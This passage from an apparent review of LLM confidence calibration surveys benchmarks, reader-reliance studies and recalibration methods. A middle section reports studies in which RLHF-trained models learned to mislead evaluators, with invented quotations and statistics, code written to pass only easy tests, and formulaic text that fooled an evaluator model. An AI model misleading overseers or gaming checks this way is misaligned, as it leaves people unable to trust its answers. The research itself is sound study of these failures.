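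This is the hard–easy effect, in which people or models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. But school arithmetic and hummingbird anatomy differ in more than difficulty, so a cleaner test would vary only the difficulty.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, built a test called LifeEval. Their preregistered study covered eleven models from 2024 and 2025. In LifeEval, a model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which they will die, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Widening the margin makes the question easier without changing the task. The team used official US life tables to calculate the true probability that each guess would fall within the margin, so LifeEval has no disputed answers, and its questions were not selected because AI models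 got them wrong.

With a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence responded to difficulty, but not enough, rising by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82.

The models' guesses were about equally good, but their confidence differed in how well it tracked difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grew as the questions got harder, on a scale where 0 means that confidence tracks difficulty perfectly and 1 means that it doesn't respond at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73, and the five that reason before answering averaged 0.17, with DeepSeek-R1 the best of them at 0.05. So the hard–easy effect isn't a fixed property of language models. But these results may overstate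 how well the models' confidence tracks difficulty in other fields, because LifeEval questions state the margin, which indicates how hard they are, and chemistry questions include no such indication.

The study also tested the models on science trivia. They were underconfident on it, except for a small Llama model, but overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. Science as a subject did not make them overconfident when the questions were easy.

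### How noise produces the pattern

Michael and colleagues explain the effect without supposing that models are boastful. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and noise alone is enough.

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, getting 90% of the easy ones right and 30% of the hard ones. It can't identify a question's difficulty for certain, but it has a hint that is correct three times out of four. When the hint indicates an easy question, the model's chance of being right is three-quarters of 90% plus a quarter of 30%, which is 75%. When the hint indicates a hard one, its chance is 45%. If the model gives exactly those numbers as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated and could not do better with the information it has.

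Suppose a researcher now sorts the questions by their true difficulty. On the easy ones, the hint is right three times out of four, so the model's confidence averages 67.5%, while its accuracy is 90%. On the hard ones, its confidence averages 52.5% and its accuracy is 30%. The model is therefore underconfident by 22.5 points on easy questions and overconfident by the same amount on hard ones. Testing it on only the hard questions would show a serious calibration problem.

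A weaker hint makes the gaps wider. If the hint were no better than a coin toss, the model would state 60% confidence in every answer and look 30 points overconfident on the hard questions. o1 came close to this. It stated 100% confidence on school mathematics, which was nearly right, and its confidence barely changed on questions that were almost impossible for it.

Noise can't make a model overconfident across a balanced mixture of questions, because overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. Across all the question sets in the study by Michael and colleagues, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The team attributes part of that gap to hard questions in the mixture, and part to models not knowing that they lack relevant facts.

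This does little to help an overseer whose questions are all hard. A materials laboratory that uses AI only for problems its own staff can't solve will get confidence scores that are too high on average, even from a model that is perfectly calibrated over everything people ask it. If difficulty causes this overconfidence, it will ease as models get better at those problems, but better models may not help if the cause lies in the field itself.

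### One format, six fields

To separate the effects of field and difficulty, a test should ask the same kind of question in several fields. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, made by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions have short, exact answers and cover law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and used models' results to make sure they were hard enough. Models answer from memory and are told to answer only if confident.

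A model can signal doubt only by abstaining, because the test doesn't ask for a confidence score. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't fully correct, which also include partly correct answers and abstentions. In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 tied for first on accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

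The latest edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Readers can use the published scores to calculate how often an overseer would receive a wrong answer.

| Model | Edition | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 56% |
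| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 7% |

An overseer who accepted every answer from GPT-5 would have been wrong more often than right. A year later, on a harder set of questions, about one in 14 of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers would have been wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had more knowledge than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave less warning, and its answers were more than three times as likely to be wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore safer for an overseer who can't check the answers, provided they have another source for the questions it declines.

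The results by field test the hypothesis less well than the design suggests, because Artificial Analysis scales the scores within each field, from the best model to the worst. Readers can use these scores to choose a model for law, but not to tell whether models in general give worse warnings in law than in software engineering. In the first edition, the leading models in the six fields came from three different laboratories. A model's overall score therefore does not reliably predict how it will do in a particular field, as Testoni and Calixto found for medical specialties.

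### Chemistry: twelve models on the same questions

A test in a single specialist field gives stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, gave twelve models four-option chemistry questions. In one example, the models had to choose the correct starting material for making a given molecule, with both written as strings of chemical notation. A person without training in chemistry could not judge the answer.

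| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.027 | 0.090 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.154 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 87.4% | 0.155 | 0.201 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 99.7% | 0.278 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4% | 92.9% | 0.214 | 0.237 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 60.8% | 0.106 | 0.173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 98.4% | 0.365 | 0.364 |

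The percentages imply a test of about 210 questions. On a test that small, even a perfectly calibrated model could easily have an ECE of 0.027 by chance, so Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as the test can measure.

Opus 4.6 must have given higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.090, better than the 0.136 it would have scored by stating its average accuracy, 83.8%, for every answer. Its low ECE therefore didn't come just from repeating that average. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 also scored better than they would have by stating their average accuracy, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.276, worse than the 0.202 it would have scored that way.

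GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B had accuracies within 1.5 points of each other, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) ranged from 0.080 to 0.278. The field, format and answer key were the same for all four models, and the questions were about equally hard for them. As on Humanity's Last Exam, this suggests that the differences in calibration come from how developers made the models.

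Zhang and colleagues theorize that a training method called on-policy distillation can make a model overconfident. The model learns by imitating a copy of itself that has seen extra material, such as a correct solution. The copy's certainty is justified because it can see the solution. The model learns to sound equally certain, but it has no solution to look at when people use it.

In their experiments, one version of this training raised the average confidence of the small model Qwen3-8B on chemistry from 90% to 97%. Accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 59 points to 48. Zhang and colleagues say the method makes overconfidence worse, but here that is true only in the sense that confidence rose. It is also uncertain whether the theory explains the table above, because the companies don't disclose how they trained most of these models.

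### Are newer models better calibrated?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not fix overconfidence. *Confidence Bench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), similarly reports that newer models are not always better calibrated. Its evidence is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst results of the 15 models tested despite being one of the newest.

The benchmark has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing at random with 25% confidence.

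But Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, so comparing it with the larger models of the previous generation mixes the effects of age and size. Within each product line, newer versions had better Brier scores. The score fell from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three versions of Claude Opus, from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145 over three versions of Claude Sonnet, and from 0.213 to 0.103 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Part of this drop comes from higher accuracy, which also lowers the Brier score. ECE fell too, although for Opus it rose slightly first. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best two models, and a better ECE than any of the models.

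These are general questions, but at least three of the models also took the chemistry test and Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 on the general questions and 0.027 on chemistry, where it knew most of the answers, so moving to a specialist field did not harm its calibration. On Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were chosen to defeat AI, its accuracy was 34.4% and its calibration error was 46. The two error measures differ, but not by nearly enough to explain the increase.

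The hypothesis seems to fit Gemini 3.1 Pro much better. Its ECE was 0.086 on the general questions and 0.278 on chemistry, although its accuracy fell by only 11 points. The prompts may explain some of this gap, since ffrench-Constant and colleagues told models that 25 means a random guess, while Zhang and colleagues gave no such guidance. The general test also included clearly unanswerable questions, to which the better models gave about 25% confidence. On chemistry, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 59 wrong answers out of 210, with an average confidence of almost 100%. A company with no chemist would have had no warning about nearly all of these errors, and the model's good calibration on general questions would have given the company no reason to expect this.

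## People who cannot check: how they read confidence and how they train it

Most users of an AI system never see a confidence score that could warn them about an answer. They see only the prose, and have to judge from its wording how much to trust the answer. Developers also train models on people's judgements of answers, so whatever sounds trustworthy to people who can't check may shape how the next model writes.

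### What readers take from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' trust in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, calculated from its token probabilities. In their first experiment, 122 people recruited online each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They never saw the internal confidence. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, and most participants had no training in the subjects.

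| Model and questions | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of readers' trust |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models are old, and the researchers chose questions that spread internal confidence evenly from low to high, so the exact values wouldn't carry over to ordinary use. But the gap is large. By the same calculation as before, experts at the institution that can review only 200 of its 1,000 answers would see about 89 of the 200 errors at an AUROC of 0.75, about 55 at 0.59, and 40 if the answers were picked at random.

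Readers were also too trusting on the multiple-choice questions. For GPT-3.5's answers, the expected calibration error of their estimates was about 0.29, mostly because they overestimated the model. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had almost the same error as the rest (0.289 against 0.292).

A second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the length of the models' explanations and whether the models said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". There were three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations were about 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and the phrase about certainty. Participants understood the phrases and trusted unsure answers less. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their trust had an AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations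 and 0.57 with none.

In that experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. To estimate what honest wording would achieve, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the two happened to match, such as a "not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In those cases, readers' trust was better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better, though still not as well as the internal confidence did. This is a reanalysis rather than a new trial, but it suggests that the model's wording leaves out much of the useful information inside the model.

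However, honest wording did not make the participants' own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. They had learned when to doubt the model, but they could not give better answers themselves. The charity manager is better off, because they can pay a solicitor when they doubt an answer.

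### Strong wording in four languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how much people rely on answers that sound certain. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, participants saw only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up.

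The team separately asked GPT-4o about 7,500 MMLU questions in each language, using a prompt with examples of how to express certainty or doubt. The last column multiplies the first two to estimate how often a reader would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong.

| Language | Readers who relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | All answers that were wrong | Estimated risk |
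|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 19% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 24% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 22% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 23% | 12% |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong less often than its answers overall, so strong wording was some evidence of accuracy. It was no guide to accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B in German, which got 77% of the strongly worded questions wrong, the same share as for all questions.

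The Japanese results show that more hedging doesn't necessarily make readers more cautious. GPT-4o used weak wording in 59% of its Japanese replies, far more than in English, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. They seem to have read "I think" as politeness. An overseer would have the same trouble with any system that hedges routinely, because people soon stop treating a phrase as a warning when it comes with most answers.

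The risk figures are rough because the reliance rates come from geography trivia and the error rates from exam questions. People might also behave differently if they saw a whole answer. The models rarely express certainty unless prompted, as they were in this study, and people rely even more on plain statements than on emphatic ones.

### What half an hour of searching is worth

An overseer who doubts an answer can try to look it up. The best evidence on how well this works is GPQA, where skilled non-experts scored only 34% after searching the web for more than half an hour per question. If they guessed evenly among the four options whenever they didn't find the answer, they found it about 12% of the time.

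Suppose an AI system is right on 80% of such questions, and a non-expert spends half an hour working out their own answer to compare. If the non-expert's mistakes are independent of the system's and spread evenly over the wrong options, the two will agree on 34% of the questions the system gets right and 22% of those it gets wrong. Agreement therefore raises the probability that the system is right from 80% to 86%, and disagreement lowers it to 77%. A check this weak would not change the charity manager's decision about legal advice, because both probabilities are below the 95% at which skipping the solicitor makes sense.

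Checking an answer can be easier than finding one, because an explanation contains specific claims to search for. But the explanation also gives reasons to believe the answer, and Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations.

### Novices follow and experts resist

People who know more about a field should be better at spotting a bad answer. To test this, a study has to vary the readers' expertise while keeping the AI's accuracy the same. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) came close in *AI Knows Best?*. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Under the study's guidelines, effective praise recognizes specific effort, rather than talent or just saying "good job". GPT-4 also judged each item, and the team fixed its accuracy at 80% (16 of every 20 items).

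| | Trained tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Mistakes on items the AI got wrong, without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Mistakes on the same kind of item, with the verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Mistakes on items the AI got right, without AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Mistakes on the same kind of item, with the verdict | 20.6% | 13.4% |

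The AI's wrong verdicts misled both groups, but misled the tutors less. The tutors also ignored more of its correct verdicts, and because those were four times as common, the tutors were slightly less accurate overall. Neither group reached the 80% they would have scored by always copying the AI. Adding a written explanation made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and did not measurably improve their accuracy.

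Chen and colleagues describe this as a paradox of expertise, but the tutors were no better than the others at the task, perhaps because everybody had just taken the same short training module. So the study shows what happens when people who feel qualified review an AI that is more accurate than they are, not what happens when the reviewer knows more. A professional background isn't enough to make someone a good reviewer. For example, many readers of a medical journal voted for the wrong diagnosis in its hard cases.

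The display also gave participants no sign of which verdicts to doubt. A system can give such a sign by declining to answer, and *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects trust in the answers it does give. In the preregistered experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. Each person chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their mind. About half the participants got advice every time. The rest had been told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and they saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

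Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, 38.2% switched when the AI had always given advice and 53.3% when it had sometimes abstained. Among the other 340, the figure fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that constant advice wears out people who feel competent, because they have to weigh each recommendation against their own view.

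People who trust their own judgement may have been reacting to the AI's advice rather than to the lack of abstentions. Where the AI abstained for one group, it advised people in the other group to change their choice, even if that choice was already good.

For overseers who can't check, the result for the other 340 people matters more. A system that abstains when unsure should be more reliable when it does give advice, so users have reason to accept more of that advice. These participants didn't, though they already accepted about seven recommendations in ten. The experiment can't show whether that was a mistake, because the AI abstained at random and all of its advice was sound. It also measured self-rated expertise, which was unrelated to how well people judged a model's answers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

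### Training on the judgement of people who cannot check

Developers turn a raw model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developers then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the reward model. If the raters can't tell which answers are correct, the model may learn to produce answers that look right.

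Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happens. They trained two small models, both now obsolete. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had the story in front of them and three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

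| | Stories, reward model built for the task | Stories, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. After the model was trained against the reward model built for the task, evaluators judged its story answers less accurately than chance. The trained model invented statistics and quotations that sounded better than the untrained model's, and its arguments contained fewer contradictions. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. It learned to write tangled programs that passed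 such tests but failed harder ones.

When the team trained models on the correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

### A failed replication

A later re-examination weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code cut each of the model's prompts to fewer than 500 tokens, while the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

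Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again shortened the stories and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only the story task with the general reward model, and they didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. About a third of the programming problems also had shortened prompts, but the researchers doubt that this explains most of the programming result.

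Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. The team argued that many developers shorten prompts to save computing power, and said it had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long source either. The original paper didn't mention this and presented the set-up as standard practice.

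If the reply is right, the experiment fairly represents an extreme case, in which the rater can't see the evidence and the model doesn't have it. This is close to the situation of a lay person rating answers about a rare disease. But the failed replication suggests that a model with access to the right answer may learn to give it even from a general reward model. Because the team restored the story to both models at once, the replication can't show how much the result depended on the rater seeing it.

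In a related experiment without human raters, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve reasoning problems by rewarding it for "yes" verdicts from an evaluator that had no answer key. Accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had found formulaic text that drew a "yes" for wrong solutions. Supplying the correct answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. If that carries over to specialist fields, a developer might need experts for only a small share of the ratings, though the experiment did not measure confidence.

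### Why assured answers score well

A reward model can favour confidence directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared copies of the same response, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. Every reward model tested preferred the high score, to varying degrees, even when raters had rejected the response. Models trained with RLHF also stated too much confidence on all the question sets, which included professional knowledge and school science.

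Such training encourages more than assertiveness. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, misleading use of true statements, and weasel words. Weasel words are a kind of hedge, so a model trained to please may become vaguer as well as more assertive, and neither habit helps an overseer work out which answers to doubt.

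Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models with informative internal confidence may write uniformly assured prose because raters prefer long, detailed explanations. They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve raters. A model usually states its answer first, and the text most likely to follow is an argument for that answer.

Tuning a model to follow instructions can also make its internal confidence less reliable. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) compared seven open models before and after such tuning. By the strictest measure, which checks the probability of every option and not only the chosen one, tuning worsened calibration for every model on every task, from common sense to medical exam questions. By looser measures, calibration sometimes improved. OLMo-7B was harmed most and Qwen2-72B least in every subject, which suggests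 that the damage depends on how each developer trained its model rather than on the field.

### Tests that reward guessing

Overconfidence could also come from the tests that developers compete on. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models learn to guess because most of these tests reward it. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and has no information about the other 40. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to those 40, and about 70 if it guesses. Guessing cannot lower the score unless wrong answers are marked lower than blanks.

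Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which are among the best-known tests of specialist knowledge.

They propose stating a confidence target in the instructions and setting the penalty to match. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns it *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 0.9. The model that guessed on 40 questions would score about −200 instead of 70.

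This argument explains reluctance to abstain better than it explains inflated confidence scores. A model that guesses and adds "I'm 30% sure" gets the same mark as one that guesses and adds "I'm certain", so right-or-wrong marking doesn't reward a model for either reporting its confidence honestly or exaggerating it. The argument fits Demir's legal test, where models picked a holding when none was right, and the medical questions about an organ that doesn't exist. The high confidence scores that came with those answers are more likely due to the preferences of reward models.

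### Three explanations

If confidence does turn out to be less reliable in fields where overseers can't check the answers, there are at least three possible causes.

There are three possible reasons why AI confidence seems less reliable in specialist fields, and each leads to different predictions. Specialist text may be scarce. Few people write about a rare disease, so models have little to learn from and few overseers know the subject. Raters may also be teaching models to sound sure, because people who can't check an answer reward confidence, and they can check least in specialist fields. Or confidence may be no less reliable there. Models make confident errors everywhere, but a cook notices a bad recipe, while the charity manager doesn't notice that a statute has been repealed.

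| Explanation | Raw model, before any ratings | Replacing lay raters with experts | Specialist and general questions of equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce text | Confidence already worse in specialist fields | Little change | Worse on specialist questions |
| Raters who can't check | Equally good in both | Clear improvement in specialist fields | Worse on specialist questions |
| Unnoticed errors | Equally good in both | Little change | The same |

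Scarce training text helps explain a model's errors, but it only weakly explains bad confidence. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a well-calibrated raw model's error rate is at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But the proof assumes the model is calibrated in a particular sense, and a model can get rare facts wrong while still giving its answers suitably low probabilities. For example, PaLM 2 almost always got district court citations wrong, but it gave its answers almost no confidence. GPT-4.1's confidence also ranked its answers no worse in the less common health specialties than in the common ones.

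Training on preferences probably inflates confidence, but the evidence doesn't show that the inflation is worse in specialist fields. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Reward models also tend to favour high confidence scores. Oh and Hwang found damage to calibration on common-sense questions that any rater could check, and their ranking of models doesn't show whether the damage was greater in medicine.

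Errors can go unnoticed without any special fault in the model, and several results fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 was as well calibrated on chemistry as the test could measure, and much of the overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam is associated with question difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't fit, because it was much worse calibrated on chemistry than on general questions, though different prompts may explain some of that gap. Unnoticed errors may also be part of the explanation about raters, because developers don't get complaints or low ratings for errors that nobody notices.

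The experiments with readers can't settle how a person's skill affects the way they read confidence. Chen and colleagues held the AI's accuracy fixed, but their tutors were no better at the task than anyone else. Wolczynski and colleagues held the quality of advice fixed, but relied on people's opinions of their own skill. In research on training, Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't compare evaluators of different ability.

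A better test would start with one raw model and a large set of its medical answers. Developers would train two versions of the model in the same way, one on physicians' ratings of those answers and the other on lay people's. Researchers would then compare the two versions' stated confidence on new medical and general questions, chosen so that both versions get the same share right. If the version with lay raters were more overconfident on medicine but not on general questions, the raters would be the cause. If the two versions were equally overconfident on both, hiring physicians as raters would not give the overseer a better warning.

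## Recalibrating confidence for a particular field

Only a developer can change who rates a model's answers during training. An institution that just uses the model can try measuring how far off the model's confidence is in one field and correcting the confidence scores, which takes fewer resources.

Suppose the charity manager wants to do this for questions about landlords' notices. The manager would collect real questions from tenants, run them through the AI system, and pay solicitors to mark each answer right or wrong. The manager would then use half of the marked answers to work out the correction and the other half to test it, because a correction nearly always looks good on the answers it was fitted to.

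### What a correction can and can't repair

The usual correction is temperature scaling. A model that chooses among options gives each one a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the scores by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. A temperature of 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. At that temperature, if a model gave its first choice 97% and three other options 1% each, the first choice would drop to 77%. The best temperature is the one that makes the correct options most probable across the marked answers.

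Recalibration can work very well. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested Laya, a small open decision model, on requests to voice assistants. One version of Laya had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.232 in English because its confidence was too low. Fitting a single temperature on 1,000 labelled requests cut the ECE to 0.022 on another 1,000.

But a correction that only stretches or shrinks one score can't improve discrimination. For example, model B from the opening section might have its 95% scores corrected to 80% and its 85% scores to 40%.

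| Model B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first five answers (four right) | 95% | 80% |
| Confidence in the other five (two right) | 85% | 40% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A correction that always turns a higher score into a higher score keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't change AUROC. This is why the rescalings that She and colleagues tried on specialist medical questions had little chance of helping.

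The charity manager benefits from the correction, because skipping the solicitor looked just about reasonable at 95% confidence but clearly isn't at 80%. The correction doesn't reduce the solicitor's fees, though, since it also shows that none of model B's answers is safe enough to accept unchecked.

Temperature scaling couldn't have made this repair. If the score is a plain probability of being right, dividing can pull 85% towards 50% but never below 50%. Platt scaling could make it, because it can also shift every score up or down. It works on the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Multiplying model B's log-odds by 1.48 and subtracting 2.97 gives 80% and 40%.

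Neither method can recover information that the vendor has removed. Jev's probabilities are rounded to two decimal places, and in Brom's Portuguese test 728 of 1,000 answers had exactly 100% on one option. Four of the 728 were wrong, and no rescaling could separate them from the other 724.

### Several fields at once

An institution that covers more than one field can benefit from correcting a model's confidence separately for each. Suppose the model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 medical and 100 legal answers, and 90 of the medical answers and 50 of the legal answers are right. A single correction would lower confidence to 70% for all of them. The pooled ECE would then be zero, but confidence would be 20 points too low in medicine and 20 points too high in law.

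Correcting each field separately would leave confidence at 90% in medicine and lower it to 50% in law. This would fix calibration in both fields and raise the pooled AUROC from 0.50 to 0.74, because the legal answers would rank below the medical ones. The institution would then know to spend its review budget on law. A law firm would still not know which answers to review first, because all its answers would have the same score.

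A model could be well calibrated across medicine as a whole but overconfident about smaller groups within it, such as pregnant patients or children with rare diseases. Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. In Brom's Portuguese test, one version of Laya had an ECE of 0.045 overall after temperature scaling but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Measured calibration error tends to be inflated in small groups, so part of that gap is probably noise, but a gap this large is unlikely to be all noise.

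Finding enough labels for every group is difficult. Brom also tried setting a separate confidence threshold for each type of request, which left about 17 labelled items per type. Thresholds based on the observed accuracy missed the 99% accuracy target in 34% to 85% of trials, and a more careful rule that required strong evidence before accepting any item accepted none.

### How many labels it takes

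For a group of answers with similar confidence, the number of labels needed to estimate accuracy *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is roughly

1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Estimating accuracy near 90% within one confidence group, with a margin of error of five points, takes about 140 expert-checked answers (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). A margin of two points takes about 860. At the five-point margin, five groups need about 700 answers, and five groups in each of ten specialties need about 7,000.

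Fitting a single temperature takes fewer labels, because every labelled answer helps set the same number. Brom suggests a few hundred labels. But a single temperature can make confidence accurate on average and still leave it wrong at the top of the scale, where an overseer decides which answers to accept without review.

An overseer may only want to know that at least 95% of the answers above some confidence threshold are correct. By Brom's calculation, that requires at least 58 labelled answers above the threshold, all of them correct. If one is wrong, the minimum rises to 92. For 99% accuracy, the minimum is 298 answers without an error, and for 99.5% it is 597.

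At £500 an answer, 140 labels would cost the charity manager £70,000, seven times the loss the manager is trying to avoid. Correcting the confidence score also requires somebody who can judge the answers, and the manager wanted the score because nobody at the charity could. This is the main dilemma of recalibration, and it is worst in fields with the fewest experts.

One reply is that experts need to label the answers only once. A national housing body could pay solicitors £350,000 to label 700 answers, then share the resulting correction with 1,000 local charities. That works out at £350 per charity, less than the £500 it costs to have one answer reviewed. This would be even easier in medicine, where examination boards already have questions with official answers.

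Sharing a correction works only if each charity's questions resemble the ones the solicitors marked. A correction fitted on English notices may be wrong in Scotland, and one fitted on examination questions may be wrong for patients. The charities also have to use the same model the correction was fitted on. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early research on Jev and similar products, reports that every study of the hosted Jev that named a version had used 1.13. Demir's legal test, the same autumn, used 1.14. A correction for the older version might still fit the newer one, but somebody would need fresh labels to find out.

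### What the thresholds promised

Brom's audit tested how far an institution can rely on a confidence threshold chosen from labelled examples. The system acts alone when its confidence reaches the threshold and passes everything else to a person. The threshold is meant to ensure that at least a target share, such as 95%, of the answers the system accepts are right.

The audit compared three main rules for choosing the threshold:

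- The point-estimate rule takes the lowest threshold at which the labelled answers reach the target. If 96 of 100 are right, it accepts a target of 95%.
- The Beta rule allows for luck. It takes the lowest threshold at which there is a 95% probability, given the labels, that true accuracy exceeds the target.
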